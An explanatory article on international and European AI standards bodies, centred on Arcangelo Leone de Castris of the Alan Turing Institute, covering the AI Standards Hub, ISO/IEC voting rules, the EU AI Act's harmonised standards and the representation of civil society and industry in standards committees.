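# Arcangelo Leone de Castris on international AI standards bodies and who takes part in them

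## Leone de Castris, the AI Standards Hub and the bodies that write AI standards

Arcangelo Leone de Castris is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). He compares how countries govern AI and works on AI standards. A standard is a document of requirements, methods or definitions that a recognised body publishes once its members reach consensus. Its use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Some AI standards define the field's vocabulary, while others describe how to test a neural network or list what a company must do to manage the risks of its AI systems. The European Union is relying on standards to supply much of the technical detail of its AI Act, so the people who write them have some say over what the law means in practice.

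The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that helps people use and write AI standards, lists Leone de Castris on its page *The Alan Turing Institute* as a research manager in the Institute's public policy programme. The job includes leading the Institute's AI governance work for BridgeAI, a UK programme to help firms adopt AI, and supporting the Hub's development. A biography that the events organiser GRC World Forums published for a November 2025 conference adds a role in JTC 21, the committee that drafts European standards for the AI Act, so Leone de Castris writes about the EU's standards while also helping to draft them. Leone de Castris still worked at the Institute in February 2026, when the *January AI policy update* (2026) in the public relations magazine Influence gave the job title as AI governance manager. The job may no longer include supporting the Hub, because the Institute has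 since begun to step back from leading it.

Leone de Castris has published fairly little signed work on the subject. A 2023 blog post, *International trends in AI governance*, drew on a survey of nine jurisdictions to describe the four that were then pursuing enforceable AI rules. A book chapter with C. Thomas followed in 2024, and a profile of the European Union, *AI Governance around the world*, in 2025. The profile is part of a series in which the Alan Turing Institute describes one jurisdiction at a time, using a common template and only primary sources. Influence also credits Leone de Castris with the Institute's later profile of the UK. The Hub and the Institute also publish a lot of unsigned text, which does not necessarily reflect Leone de Castris's own view.

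### The AI Standards Hub

The Hub launched on 12 October 2022. According to AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022), the Turing Institute led it and had two partners, the UK's measurement institute, called the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and the British Standards Institution (BSI). The government's digital department and its Office for AI supported the project.

The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four areas:

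- an observatory, which collects standards, laws and government strategies on AI;
- community and collaboration, meaning workshops and online forums;
- training, both in how to contribute to a standard and in how to read one;
- research, such as surveys of existing standards and of the gaps between them.

The Hub's main tool is its standards database, a searchable catalogue of AI standards that standards bodies have published or are still writing. Users can check a draft's progress and, while it is open for comment, follow a link to submit comments. The database held 346 standards at the end of the Hub's six-month pilot.

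The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of organisations that test and certify products, joined the partnership in March 2026. NPL and BSI are taking over the lead, while the Turing Institute moves to a new mission on AI for national resilience. The AI Standards Hub has closed its site for the transition and says it will reopen soon. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, recognised the value of the Institute's research but called for clearer focus and stronger governance.

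The fullest evidence on whether the Hub is effective comes from its pilot, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put about £1.3 million into the pilot and commissioned a consultancy, Oxford Information Labs, to evaluate it. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) draws on a user survey, 16 structured interviews, a questionnaire for DSIT and the Hub's partners, and the partners' monitoring reports. DSIT ran the survey and the interviews itself.

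By April 2023 users had opened 869 accounts on the Hub. Only 29 users, or 3.34% of account holders, answered the survey, and 25 of them answered a question on whether the Hub was already helping the UK AI community to influence standards and engage with them. Of those 25, 17 (68%) agreed. Taylor and colleagues labelled these 17 "promoters". On a neighbouring question that label covered every score from 6 to 10 out of 10, so even a lukewarm answer could have been counted as agreement.

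Taylor and colleagues urge caution about the percentages and point out that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Even if the 25 respondents had been a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from roughly 48% to 83%. The survey also collected opinions about influence rather than measuring it, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. To measure influence, an evaluator would have to follow British comments into a committee and check whether they changed the wording of a standard. Most of the interviewees said they could not judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards. The monitoring data is slightly closer to a measure of behaviour. It shows 793 clicks from the Hub's database to BSI's pages of draft standards, but nobody knows how many of those visitors went on to comment. The pilot found an audience, but the evaluation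 has no data on whether that audience changed any standard.

### SC 42, IEEE and BSI

Many organisations publish AI standards, and they differ most in who can vote. The committee with the widest international remit is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The experts who attend may work for companies or universities, but they take part under mandates from their national bodies, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute explains in *Technical Standards*. Each country has one vote, whatever its size and however many experts it sends. Participating members are obliged to vote, while observing members mainly follow the work. Outside organisations such as the OECD and Consumers International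 can join as liaisons, which gives them access to documents but no vote.

In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in SC 42. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. Leadership below that level is spread across more countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, named conveners from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China for the five main working groups. The group that SC 42 shares with ISO and IEC's software engineering committee had two conveners, both from BSI.

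SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020 and had 22 in development. ISO's list on 22 June 2026 showed 43 published documents and 49 in development. These include technical reports, which provide information but don't set requirements. Five titles on the list mention generative AI, and all five were still in development, including an amendment that adds generative AI to SC 42's basic vocabulary.

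IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association with a standards arm. It has no national delegations, and the individuals or organisations that join a standards project vote on their own behalf. A large company can therefore hold a vote in its own name at IEEE, whereas in SC 42 it has to persuade a national body to adopt its position, and enough other countries then have to agree. ASPI describes IEEE's standards arm as led by industry and dates its AI committee to February 2021.

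BSI, the UK's national standards body, represents the UK in ISO, casts its vote there and also publishes its own standards. Its AI committee, ART/1, is a mirror committee, meaning a national group that follows an international committee and decides the country's comments and vote. According to BSI's *ART/1*, the committee is responsible for mirroring both SC 42 and JTC 21 and for producing separate British work. In June 2026 it had 110 items in progress and 45 published. Many of these are also counted in SC 42's totals, because BSI republishes international standards under British reference numbers.

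The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that international standards offer companies consistent, practical help in complying with laws that are starting to diverge. A firm that sells in many countries would prefer to follow one standard.

### From proposal to publication: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a good standard to follow through the process because its dates are public and it is one of SC 42's most prominent products. IEC (2023) calls it the world's first standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard gives requirements for setting up, maintaining and continually improving one, and it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services.

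An organisation can ask an outside auditor to certify that it meets these requirements. SC 42 has written a further standard for the auditors. A certificate is evidence about how the organisation manages AI, but it does not establish that any particular AI system is accurate or safe, because the requirements apply to the organisation's procedures.

Under ISO and IEC procedure a standard passes through six stages. In ISO's list each project carries a stage number, which rises in tens:

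| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10, proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project |
| 20, preparation | A working group of experts writes a first draft |
| 30, committee | Members of the committee comment on the draft |
| 40, enquiry | National bodies comment and vote on a Draft International Standard |
| 50, approval | National bodies vote yes or no on a Final Draft International Standard |
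| 60, publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

Preliminary work on 42001 began before the first of these stages. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019. In April 2020 SC 42 approved a justification study, which makes the case for a new management system standard. In October 2020 it approved the project plan and gave the drafting to Working Group 1.

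The Hub's database entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, dates the start of the pre-draft stage to 26 August 2020 and the start of the draft stage to 9 November 2022. For more than two years, therefore, only the working group and the committee had access to the text. Anyone in the UK who opened a free account on BSI's website could then read the draft and comment on it until 2 January 2023. If the comment period opened when the draft stage began, it lasted just under eight weeks, in a project that took more than four years from the advisory group to publication. OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through the comment period, on 30 November 2022, after the experts had done most of the drafting.

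The committee then worked through the comments. The final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, is dated 22 September 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023.

National bodies can adopt an international standard without altering it, and the UK has done this twice with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI first issued it as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and withdrew that edition on 25 March 2026. A joint European and British adoption replaced it, and BSI tells customers in *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that the requirements are exactly the same. BSI offers a refund to anyone who already owned the old edition and bought the new one by mistake.

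### How the votes are counted

Consensus in ISO and IEC does not mean unanimity. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rulebook, has long set two tests, which apply both to a Draft International Standard and to a final draft:

1. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members must be in favour.
2. No more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be negative. This count includes votes from national bodies that are not participating members of the committee.

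Abstentions drop out of the count, and so do negative votes that arrive without technical reasons.

A draft can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that 30 participating members vote, 22 in favour and 8 against. The share in favour is 22/30, or 73.3%, which is above the two-thirds threshold. Six other national bodies also vote, three in favour and three against. In total, 11 of the 36 votes are negative, or 30.6%, so the draft fails because the limit is 25%.

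Now suppose the three outside bodies that voted against gave no technical reasons. Their votes no longer count, which leaves 8 negative votes out of 33, or 24.2%, so the draft passes. A national body that wants to stop a standard therefore has to give technical reasons for voting against it.

A draft can also meet the limit on negative votes but fail the two-thirds test. If the participating members vote 18 to 12, only 60% of them are in favour, so the draft fails. Twenty favourable votes from other national bodies would reduce the negative share to 12/50, or 24%, which is within the limit, but would not change the result of the two-thirds test. The participating members, the countries that have committed themselves to the committee's work, can therefore block a draft that all the other national bodies support.

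When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is harder to meet than the two-thirds majority, because it requires 75% of votes to be in favour. With 30 votes cast, eight countries with technical objections can block a draft. Project leaders therefore have a strong reason to settle objections during the comment rounds, before the ballot. The UK holds one of these votes, and ART/1 decides how BSI will cast it.

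## How different countries' AI rules rely on standards

After a committee such as SC 42 agrees on a standard, each government decides how much legal weight to give it. A government can keep the standard voluntary, accept compliance with it as evidence that a company has obeyed a law, or make it compulsory. Leone de Castris came to this subject through a wider comparison of how countries govern AI.

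### Hard and soft approaches

In the 2023 blog post, Leone de Castris presented early findings on nine jurisdictions: the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Brazil, China, India, South Korea and Singapore. Each risked holding back innovation and giving competitors an advantage if it over-regulated, but risked harmful uses of AI if it lacked clear rules. Governments also had a reason to move early, because the first countries to write rules can influence the ones that follow.

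Leone de Castris sorted the jurisdictions by how they responded. A country takes a hard approach if it relies on laws and regulations that set legally enforceable requirements for developing and deploying AI. It takes a soft approach if it tends to avoid compulsory, top-down rules. Four of the nine were pursuing hard approaches in 2023:

- Canada had adopted a Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019, which holds government bodies to principles such as procedural fairness when they use AI in administrative decisions. In June 2022 the government also tabled the AI and Data Act (AIDA), a bill that would have set risk-based rules across all sectors.
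- China had rules for private organisations on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes. In April 2023 it became the first country to propose a regulation on generative AI, and it was planning a general AI law.
- The EU was negotiating the AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI products obtain redress.
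- Brazil was discussing a draft law that took its risk-based approach from the EU, but it had no firm timetable.

Only Canada and China had already passed enforceable rules, and those rules had little in common. Canada's applied to the public sector and China's to private organisations. Leone de Castris thought the two categories were useful for following international policy but warned that they oversimplify, because every country combines hard and soft elements and countries with the same label can differ fundamentally.

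### What happened to the hard cases

Several of the jurisdictions have since moved, and one that was outside the hard group in 2023 now has a general AI law.

| Jurisdiction | Position in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Directive in force, AIDA before Parliament | AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended; the directive survived |
| China | Rules on particular technologies, a general law planned | Rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and rules on labelling AI content in September 2025 |
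| EU | AI Act and AI Liability Directive proposed | The AI Act became law in 2024; the Commission abandoned the liability proposal |
| Brazil | Draft law under discussion | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| South Korea | Outside the hard group | The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 |

The sorting has held up best where it relied on rules already in force, and its record is mixed where it relied on proposals. Canada now has binding AI rules for its own government but no AI statute for companies. The EU passed its main law, but the Commission withdrew the liability proposal in February 2025. *AI Governance Primer*, an online guide, reports that the revised Product Liability Directive now covers some of the same ground. Leone de Castris had accurately described these proposals as unfinished, but the hard category included both existing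 laws and governments' plans to legislate.

National labels can also hide rules made below the national level. *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes how the Trump administration rolled back most of the previous government's AI safety rules and individual states became the main regulators. A company in the United States may therefore face binding state rules even though the country's approach looks soft from outside.

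By 2025 Leone de Castris was using the terms more loosely. The abstract of the EU profile calls the EU's approach "harder" than that of most other jurisdictions, which makes the distinction a matter of degree. That fits the earlier caution better than a division into two separate categories.

The distinction is also of limited use for predicting how a country will use standards. China and the EU are both on the hard side, but China's labelling rules came with a compulsory national standard on how to mark AI-generated content, while companies in the EU can choose whether to follow the standards that support the AI Act.

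### The country profiles

The Institute's series of country profiles, "AI governance around the world", does not sort countries. According to the project description accompanying Leone de Castris's EU profile, every profile covers a jurisdiction's aims and principles, its definitions of the relevant technologies, its main policy initiatives and the features of its standards system. Each draws on primary sources such as laws, national strategies and standards programmes. The Institute published a UK profile in January 2026.

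The profiles share a common framework, so readers can easily compare them item by item. For example, they can check whether two countries define an AI system in the same way, or whether a national standards body has a formal role in carrying out a law. Relying on primary sources keeps commentators' disputes out of the description and lets readers check each statement against the original text.

Because the project's profiles rely on laws and strategies, they can show what governments require and hope to do, but not whether regulators enforce the rules, what compliance costs a small company or whether people are safer as a result. Judging whether the EU's model works better than the UK's would take inspection records, incident data and evidence from companies, which the profiles are not meant to provide. The profiles also go out of date quickly. The third version of the EU profile dates from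 August 2025, and within a year the EU had amended the AI Act and postponed some of its central rules.

### How a harmonised standard gets its legal effect

The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's page *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or assesses whether someone should get a loan. The Act states the requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to turn them into technical specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

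Leone de Castris describes these standards as central to the EU's framework. The process runs from the Commission's request to a legal presumption. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers, and Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, fill in the steps:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request. It negotiates the text beforehand with the European standards bodies, national experts and recognised civil society organisations. The request specifies which legal requirements the standards must cover and by when, and the standards bodies then have to accept it.
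2. JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021, drafts the standards in its working groups. Since a 2022 change to EU law, only national standards bodies can take the formal decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. Consultants usually help with this assessment. An annex maps each legal requirement to the clauses that cover it.
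4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette.
5. Companies that comply with the cited standard gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

The presumption makes the standard important even though it is voluntary. A company can meet the Act's requirements in some other way, but then it has to show on its own that it complies. Many companies will probably prefer the standard because it is more predictable.

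The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software and follows a cited standard on quality management, meaning the procedures it uses to design, check and monitor its products. An inspector would have to presume that those procedures satisfy the Act. The presumption would not cover the quality of the company's training data, or whether recruiters can properly oversee the software, unless the company also followed cited standards on those subjects.

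### One standard so far

The Commission's request, issued in May 2023, covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system complies). CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

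EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC published it in summer 2026, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, from the German data protection blog Dr. Datenschutz. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited it, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act. The other requested standards were still in development in October.

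About 41 months passed between the request and that first citation, while the AI Act itself took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal to publication. So far, experts have not worked faster than legislators here, although their expected speed is one of the usual arguments for leaving detail to standards. Standards may still prove easier to update once they exist.

The EU responded by changing the law. In mid-2026 it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that gives the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates are:

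- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and education, which is 16 months later than originally planned;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, a delay of a year.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date leaves those demands in place. The delay does help with the narrower problem of missing standards, provided that JTC 21 uses the time to finish them. The first new date falls less than 14 months after the citation of EN 18286. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to demonstrate compliance without them or hope for another postponement.

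The European Parliament's researchers point out that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Instead, it refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the code can help a developer comply, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

### How far the Commission has intervened in the drafting

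The Commission has no vote in JTC 21, even though the committee is filling in the details of a law the Commission helps to enforce. Hennessy and Mügge, two political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the Commission tries to keep some control. They read more than fifty primary documents and interviewed ten people off the record between October 2024 and March 2025.

They distinguish between granting authority to a standards body and enlisting a body that already has it. EU law gives CEN and CENELEC the authority to write harmonised standards, and the EU could in principle take it away. The EU also co-funds both organisations. ISO and IEC had their authority long before the EU recognised them, so the Commission mostly has to persuade them. The Commission is only a liaison organisation in SC 42.

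Even over the European standards bodies, the Commission has formal powers mainly at the start and end of the process, when it shapes the request for a standard and later decides whether to cite the result. In between, it has no formal right to interfere in the bodies' decisions or in the content of a standard.

AI has made that division of labour harder to maintain. A committee writing a standard on bias has to consider how much bias to allow in a system, which is partly an ethical question that technical expertise can't settle. One policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that the Commission had become more involved because of the risk that private stakeholders would decide questions of fundamental rights. The Commission's digital department told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it was involved "much more than usual" and had several officials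 following the work.

There is good evidence that officials attend. The European Commission itself says several are registered as counsellors in JTC 21 and take part in plenary, working group and task group meetings. It also says they don't draft the standards.

There is much less evidence that officials have changed the text. Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had given input when drafts in JTC 21 or SC 42 conflicted with the AI Act, and Corporate Europe Observatory reported the same. Hennessy and Mügge call these sources limited and hard to verify, and their summary table lists this kind of involvement as "not observed". The article's highlights make a stronger claim, describing the EU as "actively participating in working group discussions". The more cautious version fits the evidence better, since the article does not identify a clause that changed because an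 official objected.

Officials may, however, influence a standard without drafting any of it. A working group knows that the Commission can refuse to cite its standard, so it has good reason to listen when an official objects to a draft. Whether this influence is welcome depends on what one thinks JTC 21 should decide. Private experts have no democratic mandate to settle questions about rights, which is an argument for the Commission's presence. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

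Outsiders can't easily judge how often it happens, because the committee's discussions are confidential. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law for a harmonised AI standard to support. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the government had adopted a "pro-innovation" strategy by 2022. It told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach and to regulate the use of AI rather than the underlying technology.

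A government white paper in 2023 gave the regulators five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. But a developer applying the fairness principle to a recruitment tool still needs to know which groups to compare, what to measure and what to record. The white paper proposed that regulators point companies to standards for these details, starting with general ones on subjects such as risk management and adding standards for particular issues or sectors where necessary.

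The company with the CV-sorting software could therefore follow the same standard in both places and get different legal results. In the EU, if the company complies with EN 18286, the authorities must presume that its quality management meets the AI Act. A British regulator could treat compliance as a sign of good practice but still decide that the company had broken data protection or equality law. British product safety law has an equivalent of the harmonised standard, called a designated standard, but Parliament has not passed a general AI law to which the government could attach one.

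In *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), its digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030, the UK government presents the voluntary nature of standards as an advantage. It calls them "a more flexible alternative to regulation" because they are not written into law and can adapt more easily as technology changes. It also says that standards can complement regulation. A standard that does so helps a company meet a duty that a regulator can enforce, whereas a company that ignores a standard used in place of regulation may face no penalty unless a customer has written the standard into a contract.

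The government also uses standards to spread British policy abroad. It wrote a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, and the digital department and the National Cyber Security Centre then helped shape a European standard based on it, EN 304 223. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published the standard, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems across their lifecycle. Publication by ETSI does not give it the legal effect of EN 18286. As of late 2025, Hennessy and Mügge knew of no ETSI standard on AI that was due to become a harmonised standard under the Commission's request.

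## How civil society, academics and smaller firms can take part

In *Participating in standards development*, the AI Standards Hub calls broad participation an important precondition for standards that are sound, effective and suited to society's needs. It also accepts that charities and small firms find it hard to contribute and stay involved. In a project summary for the Hub, included in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), the Turing Institute asks for more human rights expertise and for perspectives from all parts of the world. Both texts are unsigned and state the Hub's position.

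Outsiders can know things that a committee of engineers doesn't. For example, a disability charity may have noticed that CV-sorting software marks down people with gaps in their employment history. A developer who has never come across the problem may not think to test for it.

### Four ways in

A British organisation gets the most influence by joining ART/1, BSI's AI committee. National committees in Europe are open to all interested parties, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report led by ECOS, an environmental coalition that works on standards. Companies and other organisations nominate experts, and the national body chooses which ones to send to international committees. A member of ART/1 can therefore help decide the UK's position and may also join the working group that writes the text.

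This route also takes a lot of time. In an interview for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that combining members' feedback with active participation in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months just to get access to documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and some standards bodies charge high membership fees, so an applicant should check BSI's terms first.

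Commenting on a public draft is much easier. Anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment during the public enquiry without joining the national standards body, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The main burden is the time it takes to read a technical document and write a useful comment. National deadlines sometimes fall before the European one, so it's worth checking the national body's website early. But commenters join the process late, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001, and have no vote on what happens to their comments.

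A small firm, or one of its staff, can also join an IEEE working group and vote there without going through BSI. The firm still has to find someone to attend meetings and should check the project's membership terms and fees. An IEEE vote gives no direct say over harmonised standards, which only CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI can write.

The last route is through a liaison organisation. ISO and IEC allow international and regional organisations to apply for liaison status, but each organisation has to apply separately to each committee, whose members vote on whether to admit it. A liaison organisation can comment on drafts but cannot vote. A small local charity would normally have to work through a larger body that already has access.

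European committees are easier to enter for four organisations that EU law singles out for support:

- Small Business Standards (SBS), for small firms;
- ANEC, for consumers;
- ECOS, for the environment;
- ETUC, for workers.

These four organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC technical body without applying. Their experts have the same rights as other experts in working groups, but the organisations cannot vote on the finished draft.

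### A small firm and a charity

Suppose a British firm with ten employees sells CV-sorting software in the EU, and a draft European standard would require it to run tests designed for much larger datasets than it has. Spending one day a week on ART/1 would take about 2% of the firm's staff time, and a full-time representative would take about 10%. For a company with 10,000 employees, a full-time representative would take about 0.01%.

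The firm should probably start with a public comment. It could identify the clause, explain why the test doesn't work for small datasets and propose new wording. It could also send the comment to SBS, whose experts can raise the point in the working group. Joining ART/1 makes sense if the product's survival could depend on the standard, but the firm needs to join before the public enquiry. A vote at IEEE would not solve this problem.

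A disability charity reading the same draft might choose differently. It can contribute most by giving evidence of how the software treats disabled applicants, which doesn't require following every clause. It could work with ANEC or with Equinet, a European network of equality bodies that takes part in JTC 21. If it can spare someone, it could take a seat on the ART/1 committee, where Corporate Europe Observatory found that only two of the 89 members came from civil society.

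### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources. It found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
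| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the 143 people on the list. The sample is large but incomplete, since the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including everyone on the list, 57 were missing from it. The combined share of corporations and consultancies could then be from 39%, if none of the missing people worked for them, to about 68%, if all of them did. Consultants may well be more likely to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn because they sell their expertise, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others.

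The European Commission has given two different accounts of who JTC 21's experts are. In January 2025, it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own Inclusiveness Task Group. The results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

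The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed all 24 consultants as independents, industry's share of its sample would have fallen from 55% to 38%. That label would not show whose interests the consultants represent, because they don't have to name their clients publicly. Outsiders can't check how consultants were classified in the questionnaire, or how many people answered it, because the results are on an internal platform.

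The evidence that civil society has few seats is more consistent. Corporate Europe Observatory put civil society's share of the French national committee at 4%, compared with 18% for academics and researchers. Academics held about one seat in five on the British committee. Across ISO's technical bodies, consumer interests account for less than 1% of recorded stakeholders, according to an internal ISO assessment that ECOS cites.

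About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen. ETUC lists itself, ANEC, SBS, Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and ForHumanity among the civil society bodies present. Representatives of SaferAI, another non-profit, attended as part of their national delegations. These groups can attend, but ETUC doesn't say how many people each one sent.

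### What head counts miss

A seat on a standards committee is more useful to someone who has colleagues to share the work. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed experts from JTC 21 about how they draft and negotiate. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. That is one person's estimate, but it fits Gornet's findings.

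The early stages of drafting also favour organisations that arrive prepared. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it as a starting point, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to it.

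Head counts also leave out connections between members. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend each other's comments when they worked for the same company. These accounts show that this happens, but they don't establish how often.

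Some members have more influence because of the positions they hold, which a count that weights every member equally doesn't measure. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. But SBS, the small-business organisation, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

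### The case for industry's role

The Commission argues that a strong industry presence is reasonable. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification requires people who know how companies build and test AI systems, and companies are also the main users of the finished standards. The Commission's representatives told the Copenhagen plenary that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused JTC 21's delays. Removing industry experts would probably worsen that shortage.

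Consensus rules also limit what any one group can do. A company needs a national committee's support, and the head of a delegation can't depart from the position the committee agreed. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests these limits can work. According to an expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21, large technology companies pushed for the international standard to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. Other experts objected, and the European Commission agreed with them, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line and wrote a separate standard.

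The companies didn't get their way, but the argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Long disputes are hardest on members who have to use their own time and travel money. Consensus can also produce weak standards. Gornet found that standards bodies tend to avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, which leaves companies with little practical guidance. The need for technical knowledge is a good reason to have industry experts in JTC 21, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers or clients confidential.

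### Paying for participation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, proposed ways to help civil society take part while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, drew on interviews with experts and civil society organisations. Most of the experts identified prohibitive barriers, including the time commitment, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. Galvagna cautioned that the number of interviewees was small. The paper explored three options:

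1. The EU could widen the categories of organisation that have a legal right to take part and can receive funding.
2. It could give more StandICT grants, which pay European experts to work on standards, to people from civil society.
3. It could create or fund a central hub to help subject experts contribute.

The EU had not widened the categories by February 2026, when the Commission's reply still listed only SBS, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC. A digital rights group therefore had no category of its own. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS received €1.65 million for specific projects. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets their costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory considers it often insufficient.

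StandICT grants can pay for someone to join a national delegation, which would bring civil society closer to the vote. A small charity may still struggle to release its only AI specialist, because the grant doesn't provide someone to do their usual work.

Part of the third idea already existed when Galvagna wrote, because SBS and ETUC had started JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group in January 2023, two months before the paper appeared. Through its newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by the time of the Commission's reply, the task group tells outsiders which drafts are open for comment and when comments are due. In December 2025 it also reported there that the group writing the standard on datasets needed more contributions.

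Galvagna doubted that wider participation would be enough, because representatives of civil society can't make the political and legal decisions that the Act leaves open. The paper therefore also suggested that the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", where the standards fall short. In its 2026 reply the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

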